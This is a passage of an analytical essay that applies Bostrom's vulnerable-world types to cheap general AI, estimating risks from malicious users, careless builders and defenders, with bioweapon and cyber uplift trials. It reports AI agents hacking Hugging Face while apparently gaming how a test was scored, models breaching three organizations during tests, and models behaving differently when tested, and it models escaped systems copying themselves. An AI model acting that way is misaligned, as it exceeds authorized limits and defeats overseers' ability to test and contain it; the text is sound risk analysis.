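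For moderately easy nukes, suppose that each bomb kills 50,000 people. Killing 15 percent of humanity, or 1.23 billion people, would then take 24,600 bombs. If all 8,200 people formed teams of five and nobody stopped them, they would make 1,640 bombs a year and need 15 years. This estimate already favors the attackers, because most of them would never find four others who wanted to do the same, and the police would have a year to notice each team. If only one team in ten finished its bomb, they would need 150 years. Life would be far more dangerous, especially if a rich terrorist organization started making bombs, but most cities would survive.

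With moderately easy bio-doom, only one of the same 1,640 teams would need to succeed. Even if each team had a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding in a given year, there would be about an 81 percent chance that at least one succeeded in the first year. This fits Bostrom's judgment that civilization would probably not last more than a few years.

Where a general AI falls on this scale depends on what it helps its user do, since it is not itself a weapon. It is fairly clear that a lone attacker who had one would no longer need four partners for the intellectual work, so he would not have to recruit anyone who might inform on him. If Byrnes is right about running costs, a hundred graphics cards would give him about a hundred capable assistants, but they could not do the physical work for him.

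### Counting the attackers

A simple formula separates the things we need to know:

expected deaths = *N* × *e* × *r* × *s* × *d*

Here *N* is the world's population, *e* is the share of people empowered to use the technology (with the skill, hardware and knowledge it requires), *r* is the share of empowered people who belong to the residual, *s* is the chance that an attacker succeeds, and *d* is the number of deaths per successful attack.

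Suppose that everyone is empowered, every attacker succeeds and each success kills a million people. Then 8,200 attackers would kill 8.2 billion people, the entire world population. The formula overestimates deaths here because later attackers would have fewer people left to kill, but 1,230 successful attacks would be enough to reach the threshold of 1.23 billion. Ruining a few hundred large cities might also meet Bostrom's other criterion, world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade.

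If only one person in 1,000 is empowered, the expected number of attackers falls to 8.2 and the expected number of deaths to about 8 million. That would be among the worst atrocities in history, but it is less than 1 percent of the threshold.

Expected deaths are a poor guide to the risk of devastation when a single success could kill over a billion people. If those 8.2 attackers each have a 10 percent chance of killing 1.23 billion, the expected toll is about 1 billion, which is below the threshold, yet devastation is more likely than not. The probability that at least one of *k* attackers succeeds is a more useful measure. If their chances are independent, it equals 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *s* is each attacker's chance of success. For 8.2 attackers, it is about 58 percent when each has a 10 percent chance and about 8 percent when each has a 1 percent chance.

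| People empowered | Attackers, at one in a million | Chance of at least one success, if each has 10% | Chance of at least one success, if each has 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 8.2 million | 8.2 | 58% | 8% |
| 100 million | 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 8.2 billion | 8,200 | practically certain | practically certain |

A 58 percent risk falls short of Bostrom's requirement that devastation be "extremely likely". If we read that phrase as 95 percent, reaching it would take about 28 attackers with a 10 percent chance of success each, which means 28 million empowered people. With a 1 percent chance each, it would take about 300 million empowered people. But these figures are for one round of attacks. If eight new attackers appeared every year with a 1 percent chance each, the risk would grow from 8 percent in the first year to about 56 percent over a decade.

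The first row of the table roughly matches the case in which training takes a hundred cards, since Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors could do it. If one in a million actors belongs to the residual, a group of that size would probably include none of them. This estimate is too reassuring for two reasons. The formula treats motive and means as unrelated, but people who badly want a weapon look for the means to make one. Also, someone who trains a general AI can release the weights publicly. The empowered group would then include everyone who can run the model, and the third row may be more accurate.

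### What halving the residual would do

Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want mass destruction, would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The reduction would be so small because nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be.

Let *R* be the number of people in the residual and *T* the number it would take to devastate civilization. If *R* is at least as large as *T*, devastation follows. *T* could be 1 for a pathogen that kills billions, or in the thousands for a weapon that kills a few hundred thousand people at a time. Bostrom proposes a roughly log-uniform prior for *T*, so *T* is about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000.

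Halving *R* lowers it by log<sub>10</sub> 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, and prevents only the cases in which *T* lies between *R*/2 and *R*. If the possible values of *T* below *R* span *W* orders of magnitude, halving *R* removes 0.3/*W* of the risk. This is 10 percent when *W* is 3 and 5 percent when *W* is 6, which matches Bostrom's range. With 8,200 people in the residual and a *T* that might be as low as 1, *W* is about 3.9 and the reduction is about 8 percent.

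The result changes when few people have the means. If only 8.2 members of the residual do, *W* is about 0.9, and halving their number removes about a third of the risk. Bostrom makes a similar point about the first years of a technology, when using it might require special equipment and training. He suggests that if only the staff of a certain kind of laboratory could misuse it, screening job applicants could reduce the risk significantly and allow time for other measures.

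The same logarithms apply to every factor in the formula. If expensive hardware keeps the number of empowered people a thousand times lower, it reduces the number of attackers by about as much as halving the residual ten times. It is hard to imagine education or mental health care doing as much. The cost of training and the availability of weights therefore matter much more than a modest change in how many people are violent.

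### How many people want mass killing

The figure of one in a million is a guess, and the historical record cannot confirm it. People who wanted to kill millions but had no way to do it mostly left no trace. Others may have talked about it but would have lost their nerve given the chance.

History does show that some groups belong to the residual. Bostrom notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Although the cult had plenty of money and trained scientists, its earlier attempts to use biological weapons had failed. Its members wanted to kill far more people but lacked the competence, which a general AI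 might supply.

But most violent groups are a poor guide to how many people would destroy civilization. The Irish Times also reports University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, in combat operations and to design explosive devices. This is good evidence that armed groups will use whatever AI they can get. Yet Boko Haram wants to rule territory, and a pandemic that killed its own fighters and subjects would not help it do so.

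The same problem arises with individual plots. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article, reports that Indian police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots to learn about the poison ricin. It is unclear whether the chatbots helped. Ricin does not spread from person to person, so even a successful plot would have fallen far short of devastating civilization. Anthropic also reported five cases of researchers trying to use its chatbot Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so an outsider can't easily tell how many of these researchers, if any, had bad intentions.

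The share of people who would carry out an attack surely falls as the attack becomes more destructive. Bostrom compares a hypothetical nuclear bomb that is easy to make with computer hacking, which many people already do for extortion, ideology or curiosity. He concludes that far fewer people would be willing to use nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, even fewer would release something that might kill everyone they know.

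So *r* and *d* are not independent, and one in a million may be much too high for the deadliest attacks. If only one person in a hundred million is willing to kill a billion people, there are 82 such people in the world. With one person in 1,000 empowered, the expected number of attackers is only 0.08. But an attacker who wants to kill thousands might misjudge a pathogen and kill far more, so some of the people willing to do moderate harm should also be counted.

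### What AI adds in a laboratory

The best evidence on the chance of success comes from experiments on "uplift", the improvement in people's performance when they have AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, though they made only a harmless substitute. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading language models of mid-2025 with some of their safeguards turned off.

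The AI did not help people complete all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people who had it did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent), a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

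Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but far fewer people succeeded. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is therefore evidence against a huge benefit from the models of 2025, but a moderate benefit remains possible.

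These results surprised people because the same generation of models had done well on written tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people get from practice and can't easily learn from text. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

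A second explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as having chosen the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore perhaps as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original count.

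The true rate may be lower, since Rodriguez and colleagues can't know whether the people who chose wrongly would have managed the physical work. But a person could choose materials entirely on a computer, and the models should have been good at this. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. A general AI would by definition mostly avoid mistakes in reasoning, but it would not necessarily make its users less clumsy with their hands.

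A study of work done only on computers shows the gap between thinking and doing. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four task sets with expert scores, the novices with AI beat experts who did not have it. The study had 57 participants, fewer than the laboratory trial, and they knew whether they had been given AI.

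The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, which is perhaps the study's most telling finding. The novices got less out of the models because they didn't know what to ask or which answers to trust. A general AI that could plan a long project would depend less on the user's questions, because it could tell the user what to do next and have them report back.

The strength of the remaining physical barrier is disputed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that it is weak because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills. This is expert opinion, and the trial's low completion rates are some evidence against it. However, most of the trial's participants were undergraduates working half-days for eight weeks, while a determined attacker could practice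 for years. An attacker with access to an AI-run automated laboratory, one of the concerns listed in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), would also need much less manual skill.

It would be a mistake to use the trial's 5.2 percent as *s* in the formula. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they let people do the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention, carry out the whole sequence and then cause an epidemic. These differences make the figure too high. But the trial used 2025 models, which are weaker than a general AI would be, and this makes the figure too low. We can't say which effect is larger.

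Newer trials have not settled this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the latest, in which the AI developer Reflection tested whether a version of its Beam model helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, did. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for its results to reach statistical significance. It also compared one AI model with another, so it can't show how much more either helps than the internet alone. Reflection says that laboratory trials with more capable models are at an early stage.

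All of these trials also tested novices. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London argues, in a Guardian article relayed by Digi24, that AI amplifies existing expertise and does not remove the need for it. The experts in the article say the more immediate danger comes from organizations that already have laboratories and trained staff. If they are right, *e* is smaller than the number of people who have a computer, but *s* is higher for those who remain.

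### Cyberattacks

Attacks on computers don't require manual skill, so AI might help novices more with them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned a trial to test this. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*) gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI and half without.

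The benefit of AI for completing a whole attack was generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained people. Most of the novices' gain came in the early stages, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with getting started and staying motivated. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40 percent of them had to ask at least three more times. Someone who trained a general AI at home could train it not to refuse, so the trial probably understates how much that person would gain.

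By the summer of 2026, AI was already being used in ways the trial, which tested how well novices use a chatbot, did not cover. The Irish Times reports that in July OpenAI's models autonomously hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, with about 700 AI agents working together. No novice was typing commands, so the trial could not have predicted the attack. The attack was not the work of a malicious user, and it relied on far more hardware than a private person has. If one gaming PC runs one general AI at human speed, its owner can't run 700 of them. Still, the attack shows that assessments of general AI need to consider what the system can do when someone gives it a goal and leaves it alone.

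Cyberattacks are the opposite of pathogens in the formula. Many people are willing to hack, and many already do, but today's cyberattacks kill few people. To devastate civilization, hackers would probably have to damage the economy by shutting down power, payments and supplies for years. The trial did not test anything of that kind, so it provides no evidence about *d*, and neither do the biology trials.

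### Whether one attack could kill a billion people

The most important unknown is whether there are "recipes for ruin" for a malicious user to find. This is Nielsen's term for simple, easily executed procedures that would cause immense destruction and that nobody could effectively control. If such recipes exist, a person with a general AI would be far more dangerous.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for someone who already had the plutonium. A general AI would remove this obstacle only if it discovered an easy way to produce the material, and nobody knows whether there is one. Biological weapons depend less on materials and more on knowledge, which is why so much of the research on AI and mass killing concerns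 pathogens.

Nielsen argues that an easy catastrophe could be possible even though none has happened by accident, because chance explores only a tiny part of what is possible, while a person who understands a subject can search it deliberately. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface covered in magnesium dust. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would find the idea absurd until they learned enough chemistry. After that, anyone could start a fire that burned everything in its path.

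The example shows that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends partly on accidents of circumstance, though it does not make one on Earth any more probable. Nielsen makes the same point about disease, since whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems respond to it. A general AI would make it much easier to search deliberately for such a recipe, but it could not answer every question by reasoning alone. An attacker who needed years of experiments to find a deadly recipe would face the same obstacles in the laboratory as before.

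This uncertainty also makes the table less useful, because its probabilities assume that each attacker's chance of success is independent of the others'. Their chances all depend on whether there is a recipe for an attack that kills over a billion people and that a general AI could find and help a small group carry out. Without such a recipe every attacker fails, but if one exists and somebody publishes it, many could succeed. Let *q* be the probability that a recipe exists. The overall chance of devastation from such attacks is then *q* × [1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>], where *s* is now each attacker's chance of success if the recipe exists. If *q* is 20 percent and *s* is 10 percent, a hundred attackers bring the risk to almost exactly 20 percent, and a million would not raise it above 20 percent.

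A large number of malicious users can't by itself make general AI a Type-1 vulnerability, because the death toll also depends on how destructive their attacks could be. If there is a recipe that lets one person devastate civilization, and tens of millions of people have an AI system that can find it, the chance that nobody uses it is very small, even if only one person in a million is hostile. If the worst available attack kills thousands, the same users would make the world much more violent but wouldn't come close to the 1.23 billion deaths that would count as devastation. If attacks could kill a million people each, the outcome depends on whether thousands of people could carry them out or only a handful.

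## Whether careless builders change the type of vulnerability

The danger from bombs depends mostly on how many people want an explosion. So far we have treated AI the same way, counting only the builders who want to cause destruction, because we assumed that every system does what its builder wants. If that assumption is wrong, a builder who wanted only a research assistant could end up with a misaligned system with harmful goals and the skill to pursue them. We would then have to count hobbyists, students in a hurry and startups short of money as well as the apocalyptic residual.

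*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, attributes mass harm from dangerous AI capabilities to malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failures. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes compares the accidental cases to Chernobyl, where nobody wanted a runaway chain reaction. Enrico Fermi had worked out how to control chain reactions before he started building the first reactor, but the Chernobyl accident happened because people did not follow the best practices.

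### Small risks from many builders

Suppose each person who trains a general AI has a 0.01 percent chance of accidentally devastating civilization, and that these chances are independent. With *n* builders a year, the probability of at least one accident that year is 1 − 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>. This is about 0.1 percent for 10 builders and about 63 percent for 10,000.

| Builders a year | Risk in a year, at 1 in 10,000 each | Risk in a decade, at 1 in 10,000 each | Risk in a year, at 1 in a million each | Risk in a decade, at 1 in a million each |
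|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 1% | 9.5% |

The 0.01 percent figure is made up, and nobody knows the three rates that would determine it. It would be correct if 10 percent of builders ended up with a misaligned system, 1 percent of those systems escaped their builders' control, and 10 percent of the escaped systems devastated civilization.

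If training takes a hundred graphics cards, Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors could do it. Not all of them would, so 10,000 builders a year is plausible. If we again read "extremely likely" as 95 percent, 10,000 builders a year would reach that probability in about three years.

Under these assumptions, malice adds much less risk than carelessness. If one builder in a million belongs to the residual and has a 10 percent chance of success, malice adds a risk of one in ten million per builder. Carelessness adds a risk of one in 10,000, which is a thousand times as much. Even if malicious people were a hundred times more common among builders than in the general population, carelessness would still add ten times as much risk as malice. Under the original assumptions about malice, it would be the larger risk only if the chance of an accident were below one in ten million per builder.

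### What each type requires

Cheap general AI would be a Type-1 vulnerability only if malicious users were numerous enough, and their attacks destructive enough, to make devastation extremely likely on their own. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) tries to prove that unrestricted access makes malevolent use certain, starting from the premise that "malevolent or incompetent humans" exist. The proof fails because the premise would still hold if everyone with access were merely incompetent, in which case there would be accidents but no malevolent use. The paper's conclusion that wider access makes both deliberate and inadvertent destruction more likely is better supported.

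A type-2a vulnerability would require powerful actors to have incentives to launch a dangerous system. Bostrom describes such a case in a note to his paper. A leading developer in a race to build superintelligent AI might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

Bostrom illustrates this kind of choice with the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had shown a 1 percent chance of ignition and settling the question would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first.

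Even a developer who cares only about safety can face this problem. Suppose its system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe today, and another year of work would reduce this to 0.1 percent. But a rival has a 50 percent chance of launching first, with a system that has a 5 percent chance of causing one. If the developer waits, the total risk is about 2.6 percent, so launching now looks safer.

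This reasoning assumes that the first launch ends the race. If thousands of people can train a general AI, the race ends only if the first system can stop everyone else from building their own. Otherwise, the developer's 1 percent is added to the risks from all the others. Type-2a therefore fits best when training takes a data center, or before a cheap method has spread. The two problems are connected, though. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that racing makes developers less able to be cautious or notice signs of danger, and that the spread of systems that can help with AI research makes a coordinated pause harder because more actors would have to take part.

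**Type-2b** would require many builders to gain from actions that each do a little damage. A builder with a 0.01 percent chance of killing 15 percent of humanity causes about 123,000 deaths in expectation, but their own chance of dying in that catastrophe is only about 1 in 67,000. Many people would accept that risk to start a profitable business, and most of them would never calculate the expected deaths.

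Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small part of their annual income, but that devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half the world. AI could be dangerous with far fewer people, since 10,000 builders are only about one person in 800,000.

Our case also differs from Bostrom's climate example, in which nobody could cause devastation alone, because each of our builders causes either no harm or an enormous amount. Bostrom counts imposing a risk as harm when he discusses Type-2a, and if we do the same here, Type-2b fits reasonably well. It would fit more exactly if many slightly misaligned systems, none disastrous alone, together caused devastation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists a risk of this kind, in which multiple systems pursue conflicting or emergent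 objectives that nobody intended.

For the vulnerability to be **Type-0**, the builders would have to go ahead even if they were well coordinated, and be wrong about the risk. Bostrom's real-life example of such an error is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, assuming that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. The other form contributed too, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

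Some AI researchers may already be making a similar mistake. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes complains that nearly everyone he can think of who is seeking a more powerful successor to language models describes the work as good for safety, using words such as "controllability" and "robustness". He considers them "generally sincere but mistaken". If he is right, and if they would continue even if offered an enforceable agreement to stop, they fit Type-0.

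### Between Type-0 and Type-1

In another note, Bostrom suggests viewing Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1, in which devastation requires no ill-intentioned actors. An accident like the strangelet disaster requires only "normally responsible actors" who go ahead after an ordinary amount of scrutiny.

Many of our builders would not meet that description. Someone who skips the safety tests because they take a week doesn't want to hurt anyone, but isn't being normally responsible either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a classification of AI risks by accountability, with separate categories for results that are "worse than expected", for "willful indifference" and for criminal weaponization. Bostrom's typology has no separate category for indifferent builders. They can be classed under Type-2 if they are responding to a strong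 incentive, but some people are careless without one.

Builders who act separately can also cause a disaster that they would have avoided by deciding together. Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse", and it affects people who share goals but judge the evidence differently. Suppose ten builders are deciding whether to launch a system that is in fact too dangerous, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If each decides alone, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one launches it. With 100 builders, the chance is over 99 percent. If the ten builders launch only when a majority agrees, the chance of a mistake is about three in a million. Such a disaster would not be Type-0, because coordination would have prevented it, and it would not need the bad incentives of Type-2.

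If training is cheap, the vulnerability is therefore closest to a mixture of types. It has the structure of Type-1, in which a powerful ability reaches so many people that a few dangerous ones are bound to be among them. Here, though, most of the dangerous people are careless or overconfident rather than malicious. Competition and profit make carelessness more common, which adds an element of Type-2. Pure Type-0 requires even well-informed, coordinated builders to be wrong, which is less likely because the risk of misalignment, unlike the lithium reaction, is no longer hidden. If training takes a data center, there are few builders, and Type-2a or Type-0 fits better.

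### When builders share the same mistake

The 63 percent figure depends on builders making independent mistakes. People who follow the same published method would use much of the same code and data, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the standard method has a 1 percent chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, each system built with it has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it isn't, there is no risk. Each builder's overall chance of causing a catastrophe is still 0.01 percent, and with 10 builders a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is still about 0.1 percent. But with 10,000 builders it is only about 1 percent, because a catastrophe can happen only if the method is flawed. For the same reason, using the method for more years can't raise the total risk above 1 percent, though each new method could bring a new flaw.

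Shared mistakes are worse than independent ones if it takes several failures to devastate civilization. Suppose ten thousand builders would produce one failure a year on average, and the world could cope with a single runaway system but not with ten in the same year. If the builders' mistakes were independent, ten or more failures would occur in the same year about once in ten million years. If the builders shared a flawed method, it would produce about a hundred failures at once, with a probability of about 1 percent in any given year.

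Shared safety methods have the same weakness, because a method that everybody relies on can fail for everybody. But a single correction could also fix the flaw for every builder who installs it. The best case would be a widely used safety method that many people test independently before anyone trains a powerful system with it.

### Whether misalignment would be rare

Misalignment may be so rare, or so easy to correct, that even 10,000 builders would pose little danger. A hobbyist has a good reason to correct it, since an assistant that ignores instructions is useless. Builders would also find many problems in weaker systems before anyone built a stronger one, and people who published a training method could include the fixes.

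A single runaway system might not do much damage. If one gaming PC runs one general AI at human speed, a system that escapes from it is roughly comparable to one very clever criminal who never sleeps, and the world has survived many clever criminals.

This last point is weaker than it looks, because the system could copy itself to other computers. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that by the time general AI exists, there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems. If he is right, cheap hardware increases the danger both by allowing more people to build a general AI and by giving an escaped system more places to run. The system would still have to break into those computers or pay for them, while people tried to stop it.

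The argument from weaker systems also has problems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the first general AI might not be dangerously misaligned, but more powerful systems could be. Byrnes expects the successor to language models to be much more prone to scheming and deception, so good behavior by today's chatbots would be weak evidence of how it will behave. That successor does not exist, so his expectation is hard to test. But hobbyists only have an incentive to fix problems they can see, and models can already behave differently in tests than in normal use.

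Misalignment would also have to be extremely rare. Keeping the total risk from 10,000 builders a year below 1 percent per decade would require each builder's chance of causing a catastrophe to be under about one in ten million. Experience could not establish such a low rate, because demonstrating it with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million systems without a single catastrophe, or 3,000 years at 10,000 systems a year. Researchers would instead have to understand how these systems work well enough to show that misalignment is that rare, and they mostly lack that understanding.

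If only ten organizations could build general AI, and each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 1 percent per decade. A level of safety that is adequate for a few developers can therefore be disastrous when many more can build general AI.

### The incidents of 2026

Two incidents in 2026 show that AI systems can cause harm without a malicious builder. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The attack is a small example of misalignment, because OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' ability and had not authorized an attack on another company. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken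 into three outside organizations during tests that people had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Both developers have security staff and a strong commercial interest in avoiding such incidents. A hobbyist would probably have weaker safeguards, though also far fewer agents to lose control of. But the developers had asked these systems to hack something, so the incidents are better evidence that AI systems can exceed their limits than that they form hostile goals on their own.

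The damage was also far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to stop, as when an AI system escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction.

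On this scale, the incidents look like deviations, while devastation would be at or beyond the top of the bounded range. Stix and colleagues think some contained failures may be early warnings of worse ones. In the calculation behind our 0.01 percent, the incidents make it more plausible that a system would escape its builder's control, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an escaped system could then devastate civilization.

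### Why the type changes the remedy

Threatening to punish people who cause a catastrophe would not deter the apocalyptic residual, and it would do little to deter careless builders, because they do not expect to cause one. Governments could instead punish people for skipping required precautions. That might influence builders who skip them to save money, but it would not prevent honest mistakes by builders who take every required precaution.

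Screening for malice would accomplish even less. In our example, stopping every malicious builder would remove about 0.1 percent of the risk. Screening for carelessness might help more, but carelessness is far more common than a wish to destroy civilization, and most people are careless sometimes.

Better safety methods could make a much larger difference. If a method reduced each builder's chance of an accident a hundredfold, the yearly risk from 10,000 builders with independent mistakes would fall from 63 percent to 1 percent. But if one builder in ten ignored the method, the risk would be about 10 percent, and those builders would account for more than nine-tenths of it. Getting the remaining builders to use the method would reduce the risk more than making it slightly better for everyone else.

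*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) therefore argues that alignment methods need a low "alignment tax", meaning they should add little to the cost of training and reduce performance only slightly. A large company might accept a method that doubled the cost of training, but a small group that had planned to use a hundred cards for four months would need them for eight, and some groups would skip the method. Byrnes similarly wants safety practices to be "maximally idiot-proof, and minimally expensive", although he believes nobody has even an outline of a solution for brain-like AI yet.

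Safety methods also have to be available before the cheap training method. Bostrom observes that caution by one important actor can help with a Type-0 vulnerability, but only if incautious actors do not rush in afterward. A laboratory that spent two extra years making its system safe would gain little if it then published the training method without the precautions.

Stix and colleagues add that even solving alignment would not prevent every accident, because systems can malfunction while pursuing the right goals. It would also do nothing to stop malicious users and might help them, since someone who wants to build a weapon needs an AI system that reliably follows instructions. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that the risks of misaligned AI takeover and catastrophic misuse may be anti-correlated, so learning that takeover is unrealistic could make misuse more likely.

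Nielsen (2025) thinks the basic danger is that superintelligent AI would give people great power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not any system goes rogue. In his view, much alignment work speeds up progress toward catastrophic abilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. He is right that alignment does not remove the Type-1 danger. But if accidents are anywhere near as likely as in our example, malicious users account for only a small part of the risk, and making alignment cheap enough for a hobbyist would do more good than stopping every malicious user.

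## Whether better-equipped defenders would prevent the damage

General AI, unlike a bomb, is also useful for defense, which our count of dangerous builders has so far ignored. A system that can find a way into a power company's computers can also show the company's engineers which holes to close, and whoever owns more hardware can run more copies of it. If a hobbyist has one graphics card and a large firm has a hundred thousand, the firm might fix most weaknesses before the hobbyist finds them. Cheap general AI would then be much less dangerous than an easily made bomb.

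### Cheaper training also helps large developers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" is that a model of a given ability costs less to train, so more people can train one. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that the same money buys a better model, so developers who could already afford large training runs can do more with them.

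A model's performance can be written as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money spent on training compute and *f* combines the price of hardware with the efficiency of algorithms. Progress raises *f* at every level of spending. This reduces the spending needed to reach a given performance (the access effect) and increases the performance achieved with a given amount of spending (the performance effect).

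Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a smaller company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large developer is the first to be able to build one, followed by the company and finally the individual. By then the large developer has a considerably better model. Large developers also widen the gap by keeping some of their methods secret, and they have increased their spending faster than anyone else, which widens it further.

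We can convert a gap in computing power into time. Suppose a developer has a thousand times as much computing power as a small group, and training becomes three times as efficient each year for both. The group can then match what the developer could do 6.3 years earlier. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the delay is only 3.9 years. Faster progress therefore leaves the developer less time between building a dangerous system and a small group having one, even though the developer's advantage in computing power hasn't changed.

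The performance effect doesn't by itself cancel the access effect. Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage is a fixed level of capability. Once one developer has built a system at that level, building another gets cheaper over time, however good the best systems become. Better systems reduce the danger only if their owners can use them to make that ability harmless.

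### Where a lead helps and where it doesn't

Defenders' lead in AI helps most when better models keep producing better defenses, and less when performance has a ceiling, because small developers can then catch up with large ones. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending a thousand times as much on one now would raise its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

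Whether a ceiling is dangerous depends on the task. A computer program has a finite number of flaws, and if its owners fix them all, a weaker attacker has none left to find. For a task like that, the ceiling favors defenders who reach it first. But if the best possible attack beats the best possible defense, everyone who reaches the ceiling is dangerous.

Large developers would still have more copies of the AI, which Pilz and colleagues think could give them a substantial advantage even near a performance ceiling. I think the advantage depends on whether the work can be divided. A hundred thousand copies can inspect a hundred thousand programs at once, but they can't make the volunteers in a vaccine trial develop immunity sooner.

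Some harms may have no adequate defense. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a somewhat weaker model. Knowing exactly how a poison works doesn't guarantee that an antidote exists. They think biotechnology may favor attackers so heavily that letting dangerous abilities spread would be an unacceptable risk even if the leading developers stayed well ahead.

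Large developers may also not be the first to see a danger. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear in large general models, but they note that specialized biological models can take little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took only about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which one RTX 4090 running at full speed could perform in two weeks.

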